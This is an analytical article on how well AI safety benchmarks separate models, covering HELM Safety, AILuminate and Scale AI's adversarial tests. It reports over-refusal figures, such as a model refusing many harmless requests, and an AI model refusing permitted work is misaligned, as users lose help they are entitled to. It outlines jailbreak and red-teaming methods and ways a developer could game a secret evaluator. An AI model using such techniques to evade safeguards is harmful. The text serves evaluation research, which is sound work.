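# Private, refreshed and adversarial test items for telling AI models' safety apart

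## Why safety scores bunch together and how separation is measured

A safety test for a language model is a set of prompts, mostly requests that the model should decline, and rules for scoring the replies. Developers publish test results when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use them to compare models from different companies. The leading models are often hard to tell apart this way because nearly all of them score close to the maximum. Evaluators have tried several remedies. Some keep their prompts secret (a private or held-out set), some replace the prompts at intervals, and some collect attacks through red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A few compare only models of similar general ability. Judging whether these remedies work is partly a matter of statistics, most of which are elementary.

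### Items, responses, judges and scores

An item is one prompt or scenario plus the rule for scoring the response. The target, which is the model under test, writes a response, and a judge decides whether that response was safe. The judge can be a person but is usually another language model. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, give a formal version. Each item pairs a harmful goal g with a prompt p meant to obtain it. The judge J returns 1 if the reply of model M achieves the goal and 0 if it does not. The average over all N items is the attack success rate:

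ASR(M) = (1/N) × Σ J(g, M(p))

Subtracting this from one gives the share of items the model passed, often reported as a refusal rate. (Attack success rates have troubles of their own, since two tests may count different things as a success.)

*HELM Safety*, a widely used benchmark from Stanford (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), scored 24 models on five existing tests. Four of the tests need a judge, and for these the team averaged the scores given by two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The team had also tried other judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which topped the safety ranking. It graded only 73% of one weaker model's answers, mostly because it refused to handle harmful text.

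*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzes the AILuminate safety test and finds that the choice of judge model is the largest source of uncertainty in the average score. Noise from repeating the same run contributes less than 0.5%.

### Why the scores cluster

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) listed HELM Safety scores for one model from each of six developers. On four of the five tests, all six models scored between 0.92 and 1.00. One of the four, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 items, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 is about two prompts. On the fifth test, HarmBench, which contains requests on topics such as cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, and misinformation, scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5.

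Stanford's AI measurement lab, AIMS, holds the item-by-item results behind these averages. Its *HarmBench* page covers 81 models and 400 items, 32,400 responses in all, and labels the test "saturated", meaning that most models score near the best possible value. But *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the same HELM release and concluded that HarmBench alone still had enough variation to study. It counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, and found an average pass rate of 0.67 on HarmBench, against 0.92 to 0.94 on three other HELM sets.

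The two verdicts may concern different models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when its leading models, five in the paper's analysis, are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. A pool of 81 models can average 0.67 and still have several models with similar scores at the top. In the HarmBench data, models available only through their developers averaged 0.776 and models with downloadable weights averaged 0.507, so scores vary widely lower down, but that variation gives little help to a buyer choosing between two leading products.

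Easy items are the plainest cause of clustering, and a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, makes the effect precise:

p = σ(θ − z)

Here p is the probability that a model passes an item, θ is the model's level of safety (psychometricians call it ability), and z is the item's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When θ equals z, the model passes half the time. Two models whose θ differ by one unit pass with probabilities 0.50 and 0.73 on an item whose difficulty equals the weaker model's θ. On an item four units easier, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.993, so the gap in their scores shrinks from 23 percentage points to about one, even though their θ still differ by one unit.

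An item's discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing it rises with θ. The Rasch model assumes that every item has the same discrimination, so the number of items an AI model passes contains everything its responses reveal about θ. Stanford AIMS's textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, treats this property as central. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 AI models on eight safety tests and fitted a version of the Rasch model with a separate discrimination a for each item, p = σ(a(θ − z)). Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every test, and the team rejected the equal-discrimination assumption on all eight.

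They also removed every item on which all models got the same result, since it can't show differences between them. Items that nearly every model passes add little information. In their model, the information an item yields about θ is a²p(1 − p), so an item with a pass probability of 0.98 yields about a thirteenth of what it would at 0.50. If the items are all about equally easy, a 400-item test that the leading models pass 98% of the time ranks them about as precisely as 30 items that they pass half the time.

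A second likely cause is that developers train on overlapping data and can all run the same public tests before release. The evidence for this is indirect. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and rated 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. Age and size were the two most consistent predictors in their joint analysis, with older and smaller tests more saturated. The age result fits the idea that years of tuning against a fixed target shrink the differences between models, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. The size result is partly built in, because the number of items enters their saturation index through its error term. Keeping test data private is one of the main remedies, and they found no benefit from it, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive.

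Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

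These were exam-style knowledge questions, and the measure does not carry over directly to safety, because two models that both fail a pass/fail item agree by definition. One can instead check whether many models fail the same items, and the HarmBench data suggest that they do. The AIMS lab fitted the Rasch model to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest. Given one passed and one failed response picked at random, the fitted model assigned the higher probability of passing to the passed response 92% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from differences in how often models refuse, and some from a stable ordering of items by difficulty. If models share this ordering, two models of similar safety will fail nearly the same items, and only the few items on which they differ can tell them apart.

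### Measuring separation

Separability is a single number for how well a test tells models apart. It goes back to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a method for building general chatbot tests, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to safety. The evaluator first computes a 95% confidence interval for each model's score by bootstrapping: draw items from the test at random, with replacement, recompute the score, repeat many times, and keep the middle 95% of the results. For n models,

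separability = (number of pairs whose intervals do not overlap) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

where the divisor is the number of possible pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured 75.6% for HarmBench on ten models, which is 34 pairs out of 45. Their ten included small, large, old and specialised models, and that helps. The same items would separate far fewer pairs among ten current flagships, so a separability figure always belongs to a test and a particular set of models together. Very hard tests can do badly too, since attacks that work on almost every model leave the scores bunched at the other end.

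Where two models' scores fall on the scale affects how easily a test can separate them. The standard error of a pass rate p on N items is √(p(1 − p)/N), and the standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Suppose two models refuse 98% and 99% of 400 harmful requests. The difference is 1 percentage point and its standard error is 0.86 points, so the gap is about 1.2 standard errors, well below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With refusal rates of 40% and 50%, the standard error rises to 3.5 points, but the 10-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors. The test would need over 1,100 items for the gap between 98% and 99% to reach the threshold.

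Requiring two models' confidence intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference between their scores. If the models have equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the gap reaches about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. For example, refusal rates of 40% and 48% on 400 items differ by 2.3 standard errors, which would pass an ordinary significance test, but their intervals overlap. Separating the intervals of the 98% and 99% models would take about 2,200 items.

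Giving every model the same items allows a better method, a paired test. McNemar's test uses only the items that one model passed and the other failed. For example, if model A refuses 160 of 400 requests and model B refuses 180, the rates are 1.4 standard errors apart when treated as independent samples. But suppose the models differ on only 60 items, with B alone refusing 40 and A alone refusing 20. If they were equally safe, the 60 should split about evenly, and a split of 40 to 20 is 2.6 standard errors from even. Shared failures shrink the gap between models, but they also remove noise from the comparison.

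Pairing still requires a minimum number of items that only one model fails. On a 400-item test, a model scoring 98% fails eight items and a model scoring 99% fails four. Even if those four are all among the eight, only four items distinguish the models. If the models were equally safe, all four would favor the same model by chance one time in eight. Reaching the usual 5% significance threshold takes at least six distinguishing items, however long the test is.

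Results from two recent benchmarks outside the refusal setting suggest how much pairing helps in practice. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of ten coding agents, a paired test separates 26 of the 45 pairs and an unpaired test separates 20. With 45 comparisons, some will look significant by chance, and a Holm correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests, leaves 17 of the 26. *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, has 28 models, or 378 pairs. Interval overlap separates 155 of them and corrected paired tests separate 154, so the correction seems to have cancelled whatever pairing gained. Neither method separated any pair among the five best models served through an API, although their scores ranged from 82.2% to 92.7% on about 136 items.

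All of these calculations treat the items as the only source of random variation. An interval computed by resampling items therefore leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of judge, which was the larger of the two in the AILuminate analysis.

### Different models or different developers?

A test can separate models without showing that one developer is safer than another. People often infer the second from the first, especially when a table lists one model per company. In the Future of Life Institute's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.92 on HarmBench and GPT-5 scores 0.98, and 400 items are enough to establish that difference between the two models. Showing that OpenAI's models generally refuse more than Anthropic's would require testing several models from each company to see how much they vary.

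The HarmBench scores Kaiyom and colleagues reported in 2024 allow a rough attempt at the second question, because one of their comparisons included at least two models from each of three developers. The approximate intervals below treat each score as a pass rate on the 321 prompts HELM used at the time, which if anything makes the intervals too wide.

| Developer | Model | HarmBench score | Approximate 95% interval |
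|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.88–0.94 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.86–0.93 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.81–0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.79–0.87 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Meta | Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.68–0.78 |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.59–0.69 |

Of the 28 pairs of models, 20 have intervals that do not overlap, a separability of 71%. Telling developers apart requires comparing the variation between companies with the variation within them. Anthropic's models average 0.95, OpenAI's 0.80 and Meta's 0.68, but OpenAI's own models span 26 points. Analysis of variance, the standard method, divides the variance between developers by the variance within them, after adjusting for the number of developers and models. The ratio here is 3.7, and with eight models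 from three companies it would have to exceed 5.8 to be significant at the 5% level. If the developers did not differ, differences this large would turn up about one time in ten.

More items would hardly change this, because they would make each model's score more precise without adding to the two or four models per company. Even those counts overstate the evidence, since models from one developer share training methods and data and are not independent examples of its work. Stewart and colleagues make this point about their own sample, which had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

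Another difficulty their audit found is that HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and demands to reproduce copyrighted text. Responses to the last kind probably depend on what a model memorised as much as on its willingness to refuse. A statistical model with a separate ability for each kind predicted held-out responses better than any with a single ability. When the team compared OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 of 398 items. Matching the models separately on each kind of request cut this to one item. Part of an apparent difference between developers can therefore come from the mix of items in the average, although the team cautions that the finer matching may also hide real differences in particular areas.

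### Repeating a result

A test that separates models is of limited use if nobody can confirm its result, and "confirm" has at least three meanings. One is repeatability, which means that the same team gets the same score when it runs the same test again. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent identical prompts to the same online models more than once, with the randomness setting at zero, and still did not get exactly the same responses. These differences mostly cancel out when averaged over a large test, as the AILuminate figure of under 0.5% suggests.

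Reproducibility is a stronger property, which requires that outsiders can rerun the test and get the same result. To do this, they need access to the original versions of the items, the judge and the target models. HELM Safety is fairly reproducible. Its responses are public, and Stewart and colleagues could download every item-level score and dispute what the average meant. But its judges include a specific dated version of GPT-4o, and if OpenAI withdrew that version, outsiders could no longer repeat the scoring exactly.

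Scores are comparable over time when this year's and last year's lie on the same scale. A test that never changes meets this condition as long as the procedure also stays the same, but it becomes dated and saturates. If the owner issues dated editions with fresh items, a drop in a model's score may mean only that the new items are harder. Anchor items, which stay the same across editions, make it possible to estimate the change in difficulty. The Rasch model and related methods can place AI models that answered different items on a common scale, provided that some items or AI models link the sets.

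Benchmarks that share a name can test models differently. HELM's version of HarmBench gives each request to the model directly, whereas the original applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different judge. When Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models prompts altered by an automated attack, scores fell by 26% on average. The drop was 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

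Each of the newer designs can make results harder to reproduce or compare. With a private set, only people who hold the items can reproduce the results. Regenerating the prompts can make scores harder to compare over time. When an auditor model adapts its questions to the target's answers, even the same team may get different questions on a second run.

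## AILuminate: a safety test with half its prompts kept secret

AILuminate is a safety test for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons, which owns it, is a nonprofit that grew out of the MLPerf tests of computing speed and draws its board from companies and universities. The test has one set of prompts for developers to practice on and a secret set for official grades. Both sets are drawn at random from the same pool, so comparing a model's scores on them would show whether its developers had tuned it to the practice prompts.

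### From prompt to grade

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the test, which covers twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm (violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons). Five concern other kinds of harm (nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property). The last two, sexual content and specialized advice, are harmful only in some settings. Each language has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, with 1,000 per hazard in each set. Some prompts imitate a user who asks for harmful help outright, and others imitate one who adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither user is a skilled attacker, and the team concedes that an expert who adapted to a particular model would obtain far more harmful responses.

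MLCommons hired three suppliers, and each wrote roughly a third of the prompts. The suppliers could use language models to help and could write several prompts as variants of one "seed". Their contracts forbid them to license the same prompts to anyone else. MLCommons collected more than twice as many prompts as one set needed and then split them.

On its website, MLCommons calls the 12,000 practice prompts public, but according to Ghosh and colleagues, only a tenth of them are open for anyone to download, and the rest are available on request. That means 1,200 of the 24,000 English prompts, or 5%, are fully open.

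The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. An ensemble of language models, which MLCommons calls the evaluator, then labels the response violating or non-violating. MLCommons fine-tuned some of these models on responses that three human raters had each labeled, and gave others only written instructions. It keeps the models, the training data and the rule for combining the models' labels secret. Otherwise a developer could use the evaluator as a filter in its own product and get a perfect score even if the product weren't perfectly safe.

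The rules for what counts as a violation don't always match everyday ideas of harm. Medical or legal advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not it is correct. MLCommons' FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, acknowledges that a system that refused every prompt would perform perfectly.

The score S is the percentage of responses labeled violating, so lower is better. For most grades, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

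S* = S(system) ÷ S(reference)

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less, whatever the reference scores |
| Very Good | S* no higher than one half |
| Good | S* above one half but below 1.5 |
| Fair | S* of at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

The reference comes from what MLCommons calls accessible systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons takes the two that score best and uses the worse of their scores, both overall and for each hazard. At least two small open systems therefore always get Good or better. As these systems improve, the reference gets stricter, so a chatbot can lose a grade in a later edition even if its behavior has not changed.

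### The published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems, all from 2024. These are the newest known English grades, and in June 2026 MLCommons' overview still listed version 1.0 as its safety test.

| Developer | Larger system | Smaller system |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku: Very Good |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: Good | Gemma 2 9B: Very Good |
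| Microsoft | Phi 3.5 MoE: Very Good | Phi 3.5 Mini: Good |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: Good | GPT-4o mini: Good |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: Good | Llama 3.1 8B: Good |
| Mistral, with output moderation | Mistral Large: Good | Ministral 8B: Good |
| Mistral, without it | Mistral Large: Fair | Ministral 8B: Fair |
| Allen Institute for AI | – | OLMo 7B: Poor |

Four systems are graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none is Excellent. Of the 105 possible pairs, 70 have different grades, but many of those pairs include one of the three lowest-graded systems, which are OLMo and the two unmoderated Mistral systems. MLCommons included OLMo as a control because it is older and less tuned for safety. Without these three systems, only two grades remain, and 32 of the 66 pairs have different grades.

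The leading developers' overall grades differ by a single step. Both Anthropic systems are Very Good, the OpenAI and Meta systems are all Good, and Google has one of each, with its small open model graded higher. This is weak evidence of a difference between companies, because if two Very Good grades had fallen at random among the six systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, both would have gone to the same company one time in five. Configuration matters as much as the developer does. Output moderation, a filter on the model's responses, raised both Mistral models from Fair to Good.

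The overall grades don't show whether developers differ by hazard. Hazard grades appear in a separate report on each system, and two systems that are both Good overall can have quite different results on individual hazards. Each hazard grade uses a twelfth of the prompts, which makes the sampling error about 3.5 times as large. Each also has its own reference, which can be lenient. In one report from MLCommons, the cut-offs for violent crimes imply a reference system that gave violating responses 45.6% of the time. Against that reference, a chatbot could break the rules in two of every three responses about violent crime and still be Good. No chatbot could be Poor, because the cut-off for that grade is three times the reference's rate, which is more than 100%.

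The ranking of systems can also change with the language. MLCommons has published French grades for only three systems. Mistral Large with moderation is Very Good, while Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini are Good. In English, Gemma had a higher grade than Mistral. Systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA also qualified for the French test, but their developers either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the results out. A draft Chinese edition covers 15 anonymous systems, ten of which are graded Good.

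### How grades hide and create differences

Suppose the reference system gives violating responses to 2% of the 12,000 prompts. Every system between 1% and 3% is then graded Good. The difference between 1% and 3% is about 11 standard errors, so systems with clearly different violation rates can get the same grade. But systems at 1.0% and 1.1% get different grades, Very Good and Good, although they differ by less than one standard error.

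Those standard errors cover only the choice of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues regard evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty, which agrees with the 2026 analysis of AILuminate's judges described earlier. They warn that the error band around one system's result can span several grades. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, even though this produces many false alarms. They argue that false alarms also raise the reference's score, so the ratio is largely unaffected.

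The protection is only partial, because false alarms pull the ratio toward 1. For example, if a reference truly violates 1% of the time and a chatbot 0.4%, the chatbot deserves a Very Good. But if the evaluator also flags 1% of harmless responses, the measured rates become about 2.0% and 1.4%. The ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the chatbot's grade drops to Good.

The threshold for Excellent is an absolute 12 violations in 12,000 responses, so comparison with the reference does not offset the evaluator's errors. A flawless chatbot would probably miss the grade if the evaluator wrongly flagged more than one harmless response in a thousand.

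### What the secret half adds

MLCommons keeps the official set secret to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns to handle the test prompts without becoming safer in general. MLCommons says in its FAQ that it balanced the practice and official sets so that a system should score similarly on both, and it asks developers whose two grades differ significantly to get in touch. No comparison of practice and official scores was found in the FAQ, the technical paper or the results pages. The official prompts separate some systems, but without that comparison it is unclear whether the practice prompts would have separated fewer.

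Comparing a system's practice and official scores would take little work, and the prompt sets are large enough to do it. If a system violates on 2% of prompts, the two scores should be within about 0.35 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. If it did clearly better on the practice prompts, its developer probably tuned it to them.

A close match between the practice and official scores would be harder to interpret. If the random draw put variants of the same seed into both sets, training on the practice prompts would raise both scores. Keeping prompts secret stops a model from memorizing them word for word, but it gives less protection against a model that has learned the suppliers' style.

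### How prompts leak

To test a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, MLCommons has to send the secret prompts to those servers. Nine of the 15 English results are for systems that MLCommons reached through an API, on computers run by the developer or a hosting company, which can log the prompts. MLCommons warns in its FAQ that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data by accident. A developer that went looking for the prompts would probably find them, because a burst of 12,000 mostly harmful prompts is unusual.

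Ghosh and colleagues' paper includes a questionnaire on ways the test could fail. The possible remedies for prompts leaking to developers include never sending developers the prompts, which would rule out testing most commercial systems, and having a developer's engineers confirm that they will not record the prompts.

MLCommons's published rules rely mostly on deterrence. They bar developers from tuning a system to refuse the test's topics selectively. If a developer advertises a result, the product must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the system MLCommons tested. MLCommons checks this through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers, and it can respond to a breach with a public correction or a permanent ban.

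MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to look for overfitting. This is the most direct check for a leak, because a model trained on the official prompts should do worse on fresh ones. There are no known results from such a check, and no known replacement of the official prompts since 2025. MLCommons says in the FAQ that it will replace prompts from time to time and record the changes in each release.

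Developers can also learn about the evaluator, because the online practice test uses the same secret evaluator as the official test and lets them see how it classified individual prompts. According to the questionnaire, MLCommons did not adopt a strict limit on how many evaluations a developer may run. A developer could therefore collect enough classifications to imitate the evaluator, which the secrecy was meant to prevent.

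### The jailbreak benchmark

AILuminate's ordinary prompts don't imitate skilled attackers, and a pilot study suggested that this is a large gap. PRISM Eval, a French company working with MLCommons, used a program that refined prompts against the model under test, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

MLCommons has since drafted a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) present version 0.5 in *AILuminate Security*. They send a system the 1,200 open AILuminate prompts, first unaltered and then rewritten with each of a set of publicly known attack techniques. The "Resilience Gap" is the share of non-violating responses in the first round minus the share in the second.

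Under attack, the average share of non-violating responses across 39 text systems fell by 19.8 percentage points, from 79.9% to 60.1%. Every system did worse. The overall grade fell by one step for 29 systems and by two for six. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply a reference that violates on about 15.4% of prompts, so the average system's violation rate rose from 1.3 to 2.6 times the reference rate, which moves it from Good to Fair. A smaller trial on five systems that accept images found an average drop of 25.3 points.

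The gap depends heavily on which attack techniques the team includes. Nearly every technique lowered at least one system's score by more than 30 points, but all but one also made at least one system safer. Because each technique has equal weight in the average, adding weak ones shrinks the gap.

The evaluator is another weakness. Some models in the original ensemble could not handle the longer attack prompts, so the team replaced the ensemble with a single model given written instructions. On 921 human-checked items rewritten with the attacks, this evaluator missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower in the first round, where it labeled only 20.1% of all responses as violating. If it makes more false alarms under attack, part of the measured gap comes from the evaluator rather than the chatbots. Goel and colleagues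 consider its accuracy too low for a version 1.0.

The results don't show how any particular developer's models performed, because MLCommons tested only open-weight models and withheld their names, as it does for tests still in development. It planned a version 1.0 with hidden prompts for early 2026. In February MLCommons (2026) instead introduced a new method that starts from a systematic classification of attacks, and in June its overview still listed version 0.5.

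### What outsiders can rerun

Anyone can run the demo version of AILuminate, which consists of the 1,200 open prompts, MLCommons' open-source software and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Researchers who obtain the full practice set can do the same with 12,000 prompts. Neither version uses the official evaluator, so the results may not match an official grade. The online practice test uses the official evaluator, but it is available only through MLCommons, which does not let developers publish the results under the MLCommons name.

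For the official test, even the developer receives only a grade report, which doesn't show which prompts its system failed. Outsiders have to trust MLCommons on the prompts, the evaluator and the number of violations. Employees of companies whose systems MLCommons grades helped develop the test, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included. MLCommons responds that its directors and officers have a legal duty to its mission and that outside suppliers wrote the prompts. The UL Research Institutes have analyzed the test's reliability, but according to MLCommons' *Resources*, observers from the working group that built AILuminate collaborated on that analysis.

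Outsiders can check even less of the jailbreak benchmark. They have the 1,200 original prompts, but Goel and colleagues did not disclose the attacks or the papers the attacks came from. Goel and colleagues described the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems.

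## Scale AI's private sets of human-written attacks

AILuminate's ordinary prompts imitate unskilled users. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, has instead paid skilled people to write attacks for two tests and has kept some or all of the prompts secret. The first test ranked eight models in 2024 and has since closed. The second, FORTRESS, dates from 2025 and also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

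### The 2024 leaderboard

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard used 1,000 single-message prompts written by ten full-time red-teamers. Scale chose the red-teamers through three rounds of interviews, which included live attacks on open models, and valued varied approaches over technical tricks. Their backgrounds ranged from chemistry to rhetoric and music education.

The red-teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without aiming at any particular model, because items written against one model can be unfairly hard for it. They practiced on three chatbots that were not going to be ranked, and Scale left those 212 prompts out of the test. The person who selected the final set had written none of the prompts and had seen no model's responses, so could not favor prompts that a particular model had failed on. Some bias may remain, because in earlier training the team had worked most with Llama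 2 13B Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and the last two were on the leaderboard. Scale AI notes that this could have made the test easier or harder for those models, since developers may have trained on the old attacks and the red-teamers may have learned the models' weak spots.

The same team scored the responses. One person rated each response and a second reviewed the rating. If they flagged possible harm, more reviewers looked at it, and a response counted as "high harm" only when three specialists agreed. This procedure is better at removing false alarms than at catching harmful responses that the first two raters missed, because responses they passed got no further review. Scale ranked models only by their number of high-harm responses. Its definitions allowed no high-harm rating for conspiracy theories, graphic violence or stereotyping, so a model could produce such content without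 losing rank.

| Model | High-harm responses in 1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 ± 8 | 0–16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 ± 8 | 2–18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 ± 9 | 4–22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14 ± 9 | 5–23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 ± 10 | 6–26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 ± 11 | 9–31 |
| Mistral Large | 37 ± 14 | 23–51 |
| GPT-4o | 67 ± 17 | 50–84 |

Of the 28 pairs of models, 9 have ranges that do not overlap, a separability of 32%. Six of these pair GPT-4o with each of the best six models, and the other three pair Mistral Large with each of the best three. The ranges of Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash meet only at 23. The ranges overlap in all 15 pairs among the best six models.

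Scale does not define the ± values. They match the upper half of a standard 95% interval for a proportion, which is longer than the lower half when events are rare. For 8 violations in 1,000, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 16, whereas applying the ± value in both directions gives 0 to 16. Using the correct lower halves separates 12 pairs of models instead of nine, but still none among the best six. The widest gap in that group, 8 violations against 20, is only 2.3 standard errors, which is too small to be significant after correcting for 15 comparisons. A paired test might separate some of these models, but it would need results for each prompt, and Scale published only totals.

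Although the prompts were secret and written by professionals, the models' scores were still close together because the attacks produced a high-harm response only 2.3% of the time on average. The results are also a poor way to compare developers, since OpenAI's two models differ by 47 violations, more than the gap between the best models of any two companies in the table.

Scale retired the leaderboard in January 2025. Scale AI's policy was to leave such prompts unpublished, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

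### FORTRESS and its harmless twins

In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) made the attacks harder by testing them on leading models as they wrote them. In March and April 2025, Scale's red-teamers revised each prompt until it succeeded against a model. They rotated among developers, making about a fifth of their attempts on models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the rest on models from other companies. The full set has 1,010 single-message attacks, of which 500 are public. The attacks concern weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime and fraud.

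Each attack has a benign twin, a prompt on the same topic that a model should answer. For example, one attack uses a story about a famous robbery to ask for ways around modern security systems, and its twin asks for an account of the robbery. The over-refusal score is the percentage of twins that a model refuses. GPT-4o mini classifies which responses are refusals.

The attacks use a more detailed scoring method. For each one, the red-teamers wrote four to seven yes/no questions about whether a response contains particular harmful content. Three judge models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer them, and the majority decides. If k of the q questions for a prompt get a yes, the response scores k/q, and the risk score over N prompts is

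risk = (100/N) × Σ (k/q)

A risk score of 40 could mean that a model complied fully with 40% of the attacks or that it provided 40% of the harmful content every time, so the score is not an attack success rate.

The judges agreed with human raters 89% of the time. Scale had already discarded the 60 sets of questions with the lowest agreement, so the figure probably flatters the judges. All three judges are also among the 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested. Lower is better on both scores:

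| Developer | Model | Risk | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.80 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 17.20 | 7.80 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 19.57 | 4.00 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 21.69 | 5.20 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 22.60 | 5.80 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 26.45 | 1.70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.91 | 4.20 |
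| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 28.89 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 30.77 | 5.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.09 | 13.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.28 | 3.80 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 41.89 | 5.00 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.20 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 47.51 | 2.60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 50.30 | 1.60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 51.24 | 2.40 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.77 | 5.60 |
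| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 57.18 | 2.20 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.98 | 4.20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.40 | 1.20 |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.40 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 mini | 63.35 | 1.20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (later version) | 66.29 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 78.05 | 0.60 |

### How over-refusal changes the ranking

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best risk score, but it also refused 109 of the 500 harmless requests, far more than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 with "thinking", which reasons at length before answering, is about five points worse on risk and refused only 20. Across the 26 models, low risk tends to go with high over-refusal (the rank correlation is −0.72, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders), so some of the apparent safety is general reluctance to answer. A model that refused everything would have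 a perfect risk score, as it would on AILuminate, but its over-refusal score would be 100%. Such refusals can also do harm. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) discusses security workers who are denied help by a model's safeguards.

The over-refusal score can separate models with similar risk scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini differ by just over one point on risk, but Haiku refused 13% of the harmless requests and o3-mini 5%, a gap of about 4.5 standard errors. Over-refusal also helps explain changes between versions. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, risk rose from 14 to 40 while over-refusal fell from 22% to 3.8%, so part of the apparent loss of safety may be less caution. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking then lowered risk to 20 with over-refusal almost unchanged at 4.0%, which looks like a real improvement.

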